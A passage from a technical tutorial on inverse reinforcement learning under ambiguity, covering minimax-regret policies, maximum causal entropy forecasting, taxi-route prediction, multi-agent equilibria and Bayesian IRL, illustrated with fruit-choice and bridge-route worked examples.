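No feasible reward function makes action 3 the only best action, so a user who receives a feasible one might take action 1 or action 2 and could lose 1. A reward function of (0, 0, 1) contradicts the observations, but it leads the user to action 3, which never loses more than 0.5. A reward function chosen this way conveys a safe decision but does not describe what the agent values.

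The centre also depends on the loss. In the fruit example, each value can individually be anything from 0 to 1, so the reward function with the smallest maximum error in any value is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which is feasible. Using it to estimate a − c gives 0, with a worst-case error of 1, whereas estimating a − c directly gives 0.25, with a worst-case error of 0.75. An observer who already knows the question should therefore choose the answer with the smallest worst-case error, without first choosing a reward function.

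The robust choice's advantage over an arbitrary one also depends on the loss. For any ordinary measure of distance, the robust choice can at most halve the worst-case error, as it did for Alice. With straight-line distance, it always removes at least 29%. When the loss is regret, it can remove the error entirely. Suppose the target environment is the one where the observer watched a perfect optimiser. An arbitrary choice might be the constant reward function, which permits every policy, including the worst. Choosing a reward function that makes only the observed policy optimal guarantees zero regret.

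### Two routes and three meanings of "worst case"

An observer who acts for the agent has to choose a policy, and there are several ways to measure how badly a policy might turn out. *Learning safe policies with expert guidance* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with two routes through a grid. An expert takes the top route, which returns 100 under one reward function and 70 under another. The bottom route returns 90 under both. If we assume only that the expert comes within 25 of the best return, both reward functions are feasible, because the expert falls short by at most 20.

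The table adds a third policy, which takes the top route a third of the time.

| Policy | Returns under the two reward functions | Worst return | Worst regret | Worst shortfall against the expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top route | 100 and 70 | 70 | 20 | 0 |
| Bottom route | 90 and 90 | 90 | 10 | 10 |
| Top route a third of the time | 93.3 and 83.3 | 83.3 | 6.7 | 6.7 |

Huang and colleagues maximise the worst return, which leads to the bottom route. They contrast this with apprenticeship learning, where the goal is to do at least as well as an expert under every reward function considered. That approach leads to the top route, because the bottom one does worse than the expert under the first reward function. Umar Syed and Robert Schapire gave apprenticeship learning this worst-case form in 2007, as a game in which the learner picks a policy and an opponent picks the reward function. Lazzati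 and Metelli interpret it as an early case of the robust choice, with the loss measured against the expert's return instead of the best possible return.

The worst regret is 10 for the bottom route and 20 for the top, so minimising it selects the bottom route, as does maximising the worst return. The two criteria lead to different choices once we allow mixtures of the routes. Taking the top route a third of the time lowers the worst regret from 10 to 6.7, but it also lowers the worst return from 90 to 83.3.

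Maximising the worst-case return can make a policy extremely cautious. Huang and colleagues describe rewards as weighted sums of features, with weights between −1 and 1, and apply their method to environments containing features that the expert never encountered. As far as the observer knows, a new feature could have a weight of −1, so the policy avoids it where possible. This is sensible if the feature is dangerous, such as thin ice, but wasteful if it is as harmless as a lawn. *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (2020) argues more generally that policies with the best worst-case return are often too conservative, and recommends minimising the worst-case regret as a less conservative rule.

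The fruit example shows a further weakness. The triple (0, 0, 0) is feasible, and an agent with these values gets nothing from any fruit. Every policy for {apple, cherry} therefore has a worst return of 0, and the criterion can't distinguish between them. This triple doesn't affect a policy's maximum regret, because every policy has zero regret under it.

### Picking a fruit for the agent

Suppose we take the apple with probability p and the cherry otherwise. If the agent prefers the apple, our regret is (1 − p)(a − c), which is at most 1 − p. If it prefers the cherry, our regret is p(c − a), which is at most p/2. The larger of these limits is smallest when

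1 − p = p/2

so p = 2/3 and the worst-case regret is 1/3, compared with 0.5 for always taking the apple and 1 for always taking the cherry. For any range from m to M that includes both negative and positive numbers, the same calculation gives

p = M/(M − m), with worst-case regret −mM/(M − m)

After the first choice alone, the range was [−1, 1], so we would have taken each fruit half the time, with a worst-case regret of 0.5.

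We mix the fruits with a probability of 2/3 only to limit our own loss. That probability isn't a forecast of what the agent will do, because the agent knows its own tastes and, as a perfect optimiser, takes the fruit it likes better. An observer who wants the smallest worst-case log-loss needs a different calculation.

If the reward function is known, a planner never needs to randomise, because some policy without randomness is always among the best. Randomising can help when only a set of reward functions is known. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, gives a case in which an even mixture has the best worst-case return, but he notes that letting a random number generator make part of the decision may be hard to explain to practitioners, for example in healthcare. The figure of 1/3 is also an average over the random draw. If the agent values the apple at 1 and the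 cherry at 0, our policy still takes the cherry a third of the time and then loses the full 1. An observer who has to choose once and doesn't want to randomise should take the apple.

In the earlier example with two feasible reward functions, the formula has M = 1 and m = −0.1, so the observer's mixture should take the first action 10 times out of 11. Its worst-case regret is 1/11, or about 0.09, compared with 0.1 for always taking the first action. Lazzati and Metelli suggest taking the first two actions equally often, but that would lose 0.5 under the reward function that gives them 1 and 0.

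### How the assumed limits affect the answer

Lazzati and Metelli later criticised their own worst-case rule in a paper on reward centroids. They objected that it can be too conservative, depends on how the observer limits the rewards, and is generally hard to compute.

Some limit on the rewards is necessary, because without one every policy can have infinite worst-case regret, and the rule gives no way to choose between them. In the fruit example, the triples (k, 0, 0) and (k, 0, 2k) would be feasible for every positive k, so any policy for {apple, cherry} could have arbitrarily large regret. But the behaviour doesn't show where the limits should be, and Lazzati and Metelli point out that it isn't clear what bias a particular choice introduces.

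In the fruit example we can calculate the effect. The two observed choices are the same in every row of this table.

| Assumed limits | Range of a − c | Probability of taking the apple | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each fruit is worth between 0 and 1 | −1/2 to 1 | 2/3 | 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3 |
| No fruit is worth less than 0, and together they are worth at most 1 | −1/3 to 1 | 3/4 | 1/3 × 3/4 = 1/4 |
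| As in the first row, but a cherry may be worth up to 2 | −1 to 1 | 1/2 | 1 × 1/2 = 1/2 |

The limits therefore affect the policy as well as the guarantee. Doubling all the limits in the first row would double the regret but leave the probability at 2/3, so the choice of units doesn't change the policy. The policy depends on how large one fruit's value can be relative to another's. An observer can repeat the calculation with several plausible limits, and here the policy picks the apple at least half the time under all three. Using an average instead of the worst case would also require limits or a prior distribution over the rewards.

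### Computing a robust policy

To predict a single number, the observer only has to find the ends of its range, which is a convex problem. Finding a policy's worst-case regret is harder, because the observer has to maximise the difference between the best attainable return and the policy's own return, which is a convex function of the rewards. Maximising a convex function is harder than minimising one because it can have a separate peak at each of many corners of the feasible set.

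According to *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (2012), Xu and Mannor proved that computing the policy with the smallest worst-case regret is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. They also showed that the search can be limited to mixtures of policies that are each best under at least one feasible reward function. Given a list of these policies, linear programming finds the right mixture. In the fruit example, the list contains only "take the apple" and "take the cherry", but compiling it for a large task is hard.

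A method can still perform well on typical problems when the worst case is hard. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) describes a method that builds up a list of reward functions instead of considering every one in advance. It starts with a few feasible reward functions and finds the policy with the smallest worst-case regret among them. It then searches the whole feasible set for the reward function under which that policy has the most regret, adds this function to the list and repeats. It stops when the search finds no reward function that gives the policy more regret than those already on the list. In the paper's experiments, the method needed relatively few reward functions. Finding the policy was fast, and most of the difficulty was in the search.

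An observer who settles for maximising the worst return can avoid the hardness. Huang and colleagues prove that this takes polynomial time if the observer can solve ordinary planning problems, where the reward function is known, in polynomial time. Their program has one condition for every feasible reward function. They check a proposed solution and find one condition it violates, if any, without ever listing them all. Because this method is slow in practice, they also give a simpler one that solves a single planning problem per round. After T rounds, its worst return is within an amount proportional to 1/√T of the best, so reducing this bound tenfold takes a hundred times as many rounds.

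Well-chosen limits on the reward functions can make even regret tractable to minimise. In *ROIL*, Doko, Yang and colleagues (2024) study a program that imitates an expert from scattered records of what the expert did in certain states. They consider every policy that agrees with these records and minimise the regret against the worst combination of such a policy and a reward function. Like Huang and colleagues, they treat rewards as weighted sums of features, but they require the absolute values of the weights to add up to at most 1. The worst reward function always lies at a corner of the set of permitted weights. With 20 features this set has only 40 corners, whereas letting each weight vary separately between −1 and 1 would give more than a million. Doko and colleagues solve one linear program for each corner and one more to find the policy.

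They also show that this policy is a Chebyshev centre, this time of the set of policies that agree with the records, where each policy is represented by the total amount of each feature it collects. Their limit on the weights corresponds to measuring distance by the largest difference in any one feature. For other common distance measures, finding the centre is NP-hard.

The basic version of ROIL is conservative because it includes reward functions under which the recorded actions make no sense. Doko and colleagues suggest drawing weights at random and keeping only the 10% under which the expert comes closest to being optimal. This makes the policy less conservative but weakens the guarantee, since a random sample may miss the worst reward function. The conservatism disappears if the records cover every state, because only one policy then agrees with them and ROIL recovers it exactly. The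 imitation methods LPAL and GAIL can fail in this situation because they try to match how often each state appears in the records, which may differ from how often the expert visited it.

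## Forecasting action probabilities with maximum causal entropy

An observer who has to give each action a probability can also guard against the worst case, but the forecast that does this differs from the robust policy. On the menu {apple, cherry}, the policy with the smallest worst-case regret takes the apple with probability 2/3. Used as a forecast, it has a log-loss of −ln(1/3) ≈ 1.10 if the agent takes the cherry. A forecast of 1/2 for each fruit has a log-loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.69 (1 bit) whichever fruit the agent takes. Any other forecast gives one fruit a probability below 1/2, so its worst-case loss is larger.

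This forecast depends only on which choices remain possible, not on how much the agent gains or loses by them. When the agent turned down the coin toss, the range of a − c shrank from [−1, 1] to [−0.5, 1], but the safest forecast stayed at 1/2.

The agent might still take the banana from {apple, banana} if it likes both fruits equally, so strictly the safest forecast is 1/2 there as well. An observer willing to rule out exact ties can give the apple probability 1 and incur no loss.

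### A game between the observer and nature

The general rule comes from information theory. Topsøe (1979), in *Information Theoretical Optimization Techniques*, describes a game in which an opponent called nature picks a probability distribution P from the set that is consistent with the evidence. The observer, who doesn't know P, picks a code for reporting the results and pays the average length of the messages. An ideal code uses a message of length −log q(x) for a result x that the observer expects with probability q(x). Choosing a code is therefore the same as choosing a forecast q, and the cost is the expected log-loss

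L(P, q) = −Σ P(x) log q(x)

If the observer knew P, the best forecast would be q = P, and its loss would be the entropy of P. Topsøe proved that when the set of consistent distributions is convex and their entropies are bounded, the smallest worst-case loss equals the least upper bound of those entropies, and only one forecast achieves it. That forecast is the set's maximum-entropy distribution, if the set contains one.

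Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, give a short proof for evidence that consists of averages. Suppose a driver can get to work by three routes, which cross no bridge, one bridge and two bridges. Toll records show that the driver crosses 0.5 bridges per trip on average, but not how often he or she takes each route. The most random distribution with this average has the form

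q(route) ∝ exp(θ × number of bridges)

Setting θ ≈ −0.83 gives the right average, with probabilities of 61.6%, 26.8% and 11.6%. The table compares this forecast with one of 60%, 30% and 10%, which has the same average.

| What the driver really does | Log-loss of the most random forecast | Log-loss of the other forecast |
|---|---|---|
| No bridge half the time, one bridge half the time | 0.901 | 0.857 |
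| No bridge 75% of the time, two bridges 25% | 0.901 | 0.959 |
| Exactly what the most random forecast gives | 0.901 | 0.905 |

The first column of losses is constant because log q is a fixed number plus θ times the number of bridges. The average of log q therefore depends only on the average number of bridges, which is 0.5 for every behaviour that fits the records. No other forecast can guarantee a loss below 0.901, because the driver might choose routes with the probabilities in the last row, and every other forecast would then have a higher loss.

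The set of behaviours has to be convex, because otherwise the one with the highest entropy may not give the safest forecast. "Always takes the apple" and "always takes the cherry" both have an entropy of zero, yet the safest forecast has a loss of 1 bit. So the observer must add mixtures of the two behaviours before looking for the highest entropy. Adding them doesn't change the worst-case loss, since the loss for a mixture is an average of the losses for its parts.

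### How cautious the rule is

The soft-optimal agent with λ = 0.1 takes the cherry with a probability between 50% and 98%. Maximum causal entropy forecasts 50%, the most random probability in that range, even though we know that the cherry is at least as likely as the apple. Raising the forecast to 60% would increase the worst-case loss only from 0.69 to 0.71, and would reduce the loss from 0.69 to 0.52 if the true probability is 98%.

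The rule gives this answer because it counts the agent's own randomness as part of the observer's loss. If an agent chooses by tossing a fair coin, even an observer who knows this has a loss of 0.69. Grünwald and Dawid also analyse games in which the observer minimises the worst-case excess loss, meaning the loss beyond that of somebody who knows the true probabilities. Here that rule gives the cherry a probability of 78% and an excess loss of at most 0.18, compared with up to 0.60 for the 50% forecast. For the perfect optimiser, both rules give 1/2, because somebody who knew its values would have no loss.

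Grünwald and Dawid neither recommend nor reject maximising entropy. They warn that all worst-case methods have problems and that maximising entropy can conflict with Bayesian updating, the standard way to revise probabilities when new evidence arrives.

### Feature counts and causal entropy

For behaviour that takes many steps, the evidence can again consist of averages. Let φ(s, a) be a list of features of action a in state s, such as miles of motorway and bridges crossed. The feature counts of a policy are the expected totals over a run:

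Φ(π) = E[ Σ φ(s, a) ]

*Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of a driver who covers 136.3 miles of interstate and crosses 12 bridges in a month. A model of this driver should match those totals on average for the same trips. Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng explained why in 2004. If the reward function is a weighted sum of features, θ · φ(s, a), then a policy's expected return is θ · Φ(π), where Φ(π) is its expected feature counts. Two policies with the same expected feature counts therefore have the same expected return, whatever the weights are.

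Matching the counts isn't enough to make a good forecast. A model could avoid the interstate on every trip but one, and on that trip drive round in circles for 136 miles. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, therefore choose the most random policy among those that match. They measure randomness by the causal entropy

H(π) = E[ −Σ log π(a | s) ]

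where the sum runs over the steps of the run. Each term depends only on what the agent knows when it acts. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the ordinary entropy of whole runs also includes the randomness of the environment. Maximising it would favour actions with uncertain outcomes.

Ziebart and colleagues found a similar fault in an earlier method that averaged over future states as if the agent could choose them, subject to a penalty. The method calculates the value of the future after an action as log E[exp V(s′)] instead of E[V(s′)]. A gamble with a 1% chance of a reward of 10 and otherwise nothing is then worth 5.4 instead of 0.1, so the observer would expect the agent to prefer it to a certain reward of 1.

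### Deriving the policy and its guarantee

Write Φ̂ for the agent's feature counts. To maximise causal entropy subject to Φ(π) = Φ̂, we give each feature a multiplier θ and look for the policy that maximises

H(π) + θ · (Φ(π) − Φ̂)

The term θ · Φ̂ is a constant. What remains is the expected return for the reward function θ · φ plus a bonus for randomness with λ = 1, so the solution is the soft-optimal policy for that reward function:

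Q(s, a) = θ · φ(s, a) + E[V(s′)]

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a)

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

These are the soft Bellman equations for undiscounted runs of a fixed length. V is zero after the last step, so we can solve them by working backwards.

We introduced this policy earlier as an assumption about the agent. Here we derive it from the observer's caution, without assuming that the agent receives a bonus for randomness. The agent might act out of habit, or have goals that the features don't capture.

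To see why the forecast is safe all the same, let the agent's real policy be any π_E with feature counts Φ̂. At each step the log-loss is V(s) − Q(s, a), and Q(s, a) equals θ · φ(s, a) plus the expected V of the next state. When we add up the steps, every V except the first cancels, as in potential shaping:

expected log-loss = V(s₀) − θ · Φ(π_E)

The loss depends on the agent's policy only through its feature counts, so it is the same for every policy that matches the known counts, as in the bridge example. Ziebart and colleagues conclude that, of these policies, the one with the highest causal entropy minimises the worst-case log-loss if the observer knows the transition probabilities and predicts each action from what has already happened.

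### Fitting the weights

The observer still has to find the weights θ that make the feature counts match. The fitting algorithm works as follows:

1. Average the total features over the recorded runs to estimate Φ̂, and set all weights to zero.
2. Work backwards from the last step to compute Q, V and the action probabilities.
3. Work forwards from the starting state to compute how often this policy takes each action in each state, and from that its feature counts Φ(π).
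4. Add a small multiple of Φ̂ − Φ(π) to the weights.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the counts match.

If the model crosses fewer bridges than the driver, step 4 raises the weight of bridges. The probability of the recorded actions rises fastest when the weights move in the direction Φ̂ − Φ(π), so the algorithm finds the weights that make the data most likely. Any local maximum in this search is also a global maximum. Gleave and Toyer note that searching over the action probabilities directly would be a non-convex problem, which is one reason to search over the weights instead.

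With few recorded runs, matching the observed feature counts exactly would reproduce chance variation in the sample. The usual remedy is to let the model's counts differ slightly from the observed ones, which amounts to penalising large weights. A penalty is also necessary if the agent does the same thing every time, because an action has probability 1 only if its Q-value exceeds the others by an infinite amount.

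### Predicting taxi routes

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues ran an early test in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), using over 100,000 miles of driving by 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh, recorded over 12 weeks. The road network had more than 300,000 segments, with 22 features for road type, speed, number of lanes and kinds of turn. After removing trips that were too short, circular or noisy, they fitted the weights to 20% of the rest and predicted the routes of the other 7,403 trips from their start and destination. They maximised the entropy of whole routes, which gives the same result as causal entropy when each turn leads to a known road.

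| Method | Distance shared with the real route | Trips at least 90% right | Average log-loss per route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% | gives no probabilities |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% | gives no probabilities |
| Boltzmann-rational model | 77.3% | 50.4% | 7.91 |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% | 6.85 |

Maximum margin planning looks for weights under which the observed routes score higher than all others by a clear margin. Maximum entropy was only slightly better than the Boltzmann-rational model at predicting a single route, but its probabilities were much better. Its log-loss was lower by 1.06, which means it typically gave the real route almost three times the probability that the Boltzmann-rational model did.

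The two models give different predictions even when all routes are equally good. Suppose there are three routes. One splits off at the first junction, and the other two separate at a later junction. The maximum entropy model gives each route a probability of 1/3. In the Boltzmann-rational model, the driver is equally likely to take either branch at each junction, so the first route has a probability of 1/2 and the other two have 1/4 each.

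Ziebart and colleagues later evaluated the causal version on a simulated mechanic who tests and repairs parts of a car that won't start. The causal version predicted the mechanic's next action better than a model based on past frequencies, even when that model had ten times as much data.

Models in this family now handle much larger problems. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026) reviews their use in travel research. One model it describes replaces the weighted sum of features with a neural network and has predicted the routes of Shanghai taxis to destinations absent from its training data. Another plans on road networks with hundreds of millions of states. Researchers have also used IRL to generate whole daily schedules from a large travel survey, including for combinations of circumstances held back from training.

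### Moving the fitted reward to new dynamics

All these tests stay close to the conditions in which the researchers collected the data. In an environment with other transition probabilities, we can still solve the soft Bellman equations for the fitted weights, which gives a new value V′(s₀) and a new forecast. If Φ′ stands for the agent's feature counts in the new environment, the expected log-loss is

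V′(s₀) − θ · Φ′

Nobody has measured Φ′. The old counts restrict it only if we assume something about why the agent behaved as it did, so the guarantee doesn't carry over.

With the three routes to work, this can go wrong if the one-bridge route closes. The fitted weight then gives probabilities of 84% for no bridge and 16% for two bridges. That forecast would be right for a soft-optimal driver who simply dislikes bridges. But suppose the driver took the one-bridge route every other day to drop a child at a school on an island, and now has to cross two bridges on those days. The log-loss rises to 1.01, more than the 0.901 guaranteed before the closure. Forecasting 1/2 for each remaining route would give a log-loss of only 0.69.

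In the fruit example, the fitted reward does even worse. The features are the numbers of apples, bananas and cherries that the agent gets. With all weights at zero, the model gives each option a probability of one half, so the expected totals over the two menus are 1 apple, half a banana and a quarter of a cherry. The agent got 2 apples and nothing else. Adding the difference between the actual and expected totals to the weights makes the apple's weight 1, the banana's −1/2 and the cherry's −1/4. With these weights, the probability that the agent picks the apple from {apple, cherry} is already 78%, and further steps push it towards 100%.

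Yet the values (0.6, 0.2, 0.9) fit both observed choices, and an agent with those values would take the cherry. The cherry's weight fell only because the agent refused a 50% chance of getting one. A penalty on large weights would keep the forecast from approaching 100%, but the forecast would still favour the apple.

In *Discriminative System Identification via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, Chen and Ziebart solve the reverse problem of predicting how an unknown system responds to one controller from averages measured under others. To minimise the worst-case loss, their forecast has to weight the features by the probability of the actions under the old controllers divided by their probability under the new one. By the same reasoning, an observer would need such a correction after the environment changed, even if the agent kept its old action probabilities. If the agent adapts,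 the observer has to assume that its reward function stays the same, and then check whether the feasible reward functions imply the same behaviour in the new environment.

Tran and colleagues find little evidence on how well such models predict responses to real interventions, or behaviour in another road network. They also explain how a fitted reward can mislead. A model may infer that someone likes staying at home when childcare keeps them there, and then wrongly predict that they will stay in after the childcare problem is solved.

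### Other losses and a different body

Grünwald and Dawid show that each loss, not only log-loss, has its own version of entropy, and that maximising it gives a robust answer under fairly general conditions. Suppose an observer has to name the driver's route while all three are open, and counts only wrong answers. Always naming the route without a bridge is wrong at most half the time, and no other rule can guarantee a lower error rate. Spreading the answers over all three routes, as the log-loss forecast does, has no advantage here.

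In 2016, Chen, Monfort and colleagues, in *Adversarial Inverse Optimal Control for General Imitation Learning Losses and Embodiment Transfer*, extended the game to sequences of actions with other losses. They also let the imitator have a different body from the demonstrator. For instance, a robot may have to follow a slower one that can walk over barriers, although it has to go round them itself. The learner picks a policy x for its own body, and an adversary picks a policy y for the demonstrator's body. The learner then solves

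min max E[ Σ loss(learner's state, demonstrator's state) ]

with the minimum over x, and the maximum over every y that matches the demonstrator's feature counts. The loss might be the distance between the two robots at each step.

Chen and colleagues turn the matching condition into weights on the features, which they adjust much as in the fitting algorithm above. For given weights, both players choose among deterministic policies and may randomise over them. There are too many policies to list, so each player starts with a few. The algorithm solves this small game, finds each player's best reply to the other's mixture, which is an ordinary planning problem, and adds that reply to the player's own set of policies. It repeats this until neither player can improve.

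If the demonstrator's true policy satisfies the constraints, the learner's expected loss is at most the value of the game. When the features are rich enough that only the true policy satisfies them, the learner does as well as if it knew that policy. This protects the learner against uncertainty about the demonstrator, even though their bodies differ. But the demonstrator still acts in the environment where the observer measured its features, so the result doesn't predict how the demonstrator would behave under new dynamics.

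On simulated 9-by-9 grids, the method stayed closer to the demonstrator than maximum margin planning did. It kept this advantage when the learner's moves were less reliable than the demonstrator's, or when up to 60 obstacles blocked only the learner. After training on 23 recordings of a human operator turning a camera at basketball games, it also followed the operator's movements in 23 other recordings more closely than several regression methods did. Chen and colleagues didn't compare the method with maximum causal entropy in these experiments, so the results don't show how much the different loss contributed.

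Maximum entropy behaves strangely when a road network contains a loop with two alternative ways round and trips can last any length of time. The number of possible routes doubles with every lap, so the probabilities can add up to 1 only if each lap reduces the route's total reward by more than ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The fitted weights must satisfy this condition even if no driver ever goes near the loop. The adversarial method has no such restriction.

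### Several agents at once

Drivers choosing routes at rush hour affect one another's journeys, so each driver's best route depends on what the others do. *Computational Rationalization* deals with this by replacing optimality with regret, the game theorist's term for how much a player could gain on average by switching from one action to another. In a correlated equilibrium, a signal such as a traffic light recommends an action to each player, and no player can gain by departing from that recommendation.

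Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell observe the players' joint behaviour but don't know the weights they place on time, fuel and other features. Regret is how much players could gain by switching actions, and the forecast must have no more of it than the observed behaviour for every possible set of weights. They prove that this requirement is equivalent to a set of linear conditions, which they call the inverse correlated equilibrium. The most random distribution that meets these conditions has the smallest worst-case log-loss if the true behaviour meets them too. The number of observations needed grows only with the logarithm of the product of the number of possible switches and the number of features.

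In a simulation, seven drivers each choose one of four routes home, which gives 16,384 possible outcomes. The method came close to its best log-loss after 16 observations. Counting how often each outcome occurred gave better forecasts, but only after about 10,000 observations.

To predict behaviour in a changed game, Waugh and colleagues also assume that, for any weights, regret in the new game is at most a fixed multiple of regret in the old one. Roughly, this means that people who played well in the old game will also play well in the new one. Since this may be false, the method penalises violations of the conditions rather than forbidding them. The table compares its log-loss in four new games with that of a logistic model that predicts outcomes from their features without using regret. Predicting with the true probabilities would give a log-loss of about 2.7.

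| Change to the game | Inverse correlated equilibrium | Logistic model |
|---|---|---|
| A new highway | 3.09 | 4.18 |
| An eighth driver | 3.48 | 4.06 |
| Fuel matters more | 3.14 | 3.50 |
| Roadworks on the main road | 2.97 | 3.35 |

These simulated drivers were close to a correlated equilibrium, so the assumption about regret suited them well. Real commuters might need weeks to find good routes after a new highway opens, and until then a forecast that assumes they choose routes as well as they did before could be overconfident.

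## Averaging over the reward functions that fit

A forecast of 1/2 for each fruit on the menu {apple, cherry} never has a log-loss above 1 bit, but it doesn't reflect that the apple is better than the cherry in most of the feasible set. An observer who can say how probable each feasible reward function is can average over all of them instead of guarding against the worst one. Averaging gives up the guarantee but reduces the expected error if the probabilities are right. Lazzati and Metelli present it as a compromise between picking an arbitrary feasible reward function, which is too optimistic, and using the worst-case rule, which can be too cautious.

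### From a prior to a posterior

In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treated IRL as a problem of updating beliefs. The observer starts with a prior P(r), which describes how probable each reward function seems before the agent has done anything. The behaviour model supplies the likelihood, the probability of the observed actions if r were the true reward function. Bayes' theorem combines them into the posterior:

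P(r | data) = P(data | r) × P(r) / P(data)

Ramachandran and Amir assume a Boltzmann-rational agent, so the likelihood of a reward function r is the product of the probabilities that such an agent, with reward r, would make each observed choice. A choice that would be a mistake under r makes r less probable but doesn't rule it out, so the observer doesn't have to assume that the agent never makes mistakes.

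For a perfect optimiser, leaving ties aside, the likelihood is 1 if r fits the observations and 0 if it does not, so the posterior is the prior restricted to the feasible set. Suppose that before watching the agent we consider all triples (a, b, c) between 0 and 1 equally likely. The six possible orders of the fruits then have the same probability. When the agent takes the apple over the banana, three orders remain, and the apple is ahead of the cherry in two of them. The probability that the agent prefers the apple to the cherry is therefore 2/3.

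When the agent also refuses the coin toss, we can exclude the triples with c > 2a. That leaves 11/24 of the cube, and the part where the apple is best is still 1/3 of the cube, so the probability rises to

(1/3) / (11/24) = 8/11 ≈ 73%

The change is small because the refusal was no surprise. After the first choice, we would already have given it a probability of 11/12.

The prior need not be uniform. Ramachandran and Amir suggest one that peaks at zero if most states hardly matter to the agent, and one that peaks at both ends of the range if a few states are goals. In their tests on adventure games, where an agent looks for treasure in a dungeon, a prior under which similar situations tend to have similar rewards led to more accurate estimates than a uniform or bell-shaped one.

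### A forecast and a plan

The posterior can be used to forecast what the agent will do, or to choose an action on its behalf. To forecast, we average the policies that the feasible reward functions lead to in the target environment:

P(a | s) = average of π_r(a | s) over the posterior

Here π_r is the policy of an agent with reward function r. In the fruit example, each triple predicts one fruit with certainty. The triples that predict the apple have a total probability of 8/11, so the forecast is 8/11 for the apple and 3/11 for the cherry. This forecast minimises expected log-loss under the posterior.

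To act on the agent's behalf, we want the policy with the least expected regret. Ramachandran and Amir proved that this is the optimal policy for the mean reward function. The best attainable return doesn't depend on our policy, so minimizing expected regret means maximizing expected return. Returns are linear in the rewards, so a policy's average return over the posterior equals its return under the mean reward function. In the fruit example, the mean rewards are 31/44 ≈ 0.70 for the apple and 21/44 ≈ 0.48 for the cherry, so we should always take the apple rather than take it 8 times out of 11.

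The table compares four probabilities for the apple, both as policies and as forecasts.

| Probability of the apple | Expected regret | Worst-case regret | Expected log-loss | Worst-case log-loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 1.00 bits | 1.00 bits |
| 2/3 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.86 bits | 1.58 bits |
| 8/11 | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.85 bits | 1.87 bits |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.50 | infinite | infinite |

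Each row is the best answer by one of the four measures. The 8/11 forecast's loss is only 0.15 bits lower on average than the safest forecast's, and it is 0.87 bits higher if the agent takes the cherry. Using the mean-reward policy as a forecast would be a serious mistake, because it gives the cherry a probability of 0 and the agent might well take it.

The mean-reward policy may even choose something that the agent certainly would not. Suppose a friend loves either opera or football but not both, and we consider the two equally likely. An evening at the one our friend loves is worth 1, an evening at the other is worth 0, and a film is worth 0.6 either way. The mean reward is 0.5 each for opera and football and 0.6 for the film, so if we have to buy our friend's ticket, we should buy one for the film. But our friend would choose the one they love, so when we predict their choice, we should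 give the film a probability of 0.

The two answers also differ for an agent that chooses noisily. The feasible set of the soft-optimal agent with λ = 0.1 is a line segment on which the cherry is worth between 0 and 0.4 more than the apple. If all points on the segment are equally likely, the average probability that the agent takes the cherry is 83%. An agent with exactly the mean difference of 0.2 would take the cherry 88% of the time, so replacing the posterior with its mean makes the forecast too confident.

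If the agent will make several choices, we have to average over whole sequences of them. Suppose our perfect optimiser faces {apple, cherry} twice. The probability that it takes the apple both times is 8/11, not (8/11)² ≈ 53%, because its reward function is the same both times. After seeing the first choice, we can predict the second with certainty, again ignoring ties.

### Computing the posterior

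For a longer task, the observer can't calculate the posterior by hand. P(data) is an integral over all reward functions, and evaluating the likelihood of even one of them requires solving a planning problem. Ramachandran and Amir avoid the integral by moving randomly among reward functions in such a way that the time spent near each one is proportional to its posterior probability. Their algorithm, PolicyWalk, works on a grid of reward functions:

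1. Start at a random reward function r and compute its optimal policy.
2. Pick a neighbouring reward function r′ at random.
3. Check whether the current policy is still optimal for r′. If it isn't, improve it until it is, which usually takes only a few steps.
4. Move to r′ with probability min(1, P(r′ | data)/P(r | data)), and otherwise stay at r.
5. Repeat from step 2, and average over the reward functions visited.

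P(data) cancels in step 4, so nobody has to compute it.

Ramachandran and Amir prove that with a uniform prior and N states, the number of steps needed grows only as N² if the rewards are at most of order 1/N. They consider this condition harmless because multiplying all rewards by the same positive number doesn't change the optimal policy. But if the noise parameter β stays the same, shrinking the rewards makes the agent act more randomly, and when they are tiny it chooses almost at random. Under their condition, a record of N choices can change the relative probability of two reward functions by no more than a constant factor, so the theorem guarantees speed only when the behaviour reveals little about the rewards.

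In simulated environments with 10 to 1,000 states, Ramachandran and Amir's estimates were closer to the true rewards than those from Ng and Russell's algorithm, and led to better policies. However, the learner acted in the same environment as the agent. Ramachandran and Amir ended by asking how well the results would hold up if the two faced different transition probabilities.

Later methods are faster because they work with Q instead of r. Finding Q for a given reward function requires solving a planning problem, but computing r from Q only requires subtracting the discounted expected value of the next state. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses this to sample from the posterior, and scales better than PolicyWalk. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replace sampling with a neural network that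 outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each Q-value. Their method is the first Bayesian IRL method to learn from raw pixels, which they demonstrated on two Atari games.

Bajgar and colleagues also use a quick approximation to the averaged forecast. Suppose the Q-values of two actions differ by m on average, and this difference has variance v. The probability of the action with the higher mean is then roughly

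1 / (1 + exp(−(m/β) / √(1 + 0.30 v/β²)))

As v increases, the forecast moves towards 1/2. For the soft-optimal agent choosing between the apple and the cherry, where β equals λ, the formula gives 84%, close to the exact 83%.

### A prior that gives every policy the same chance

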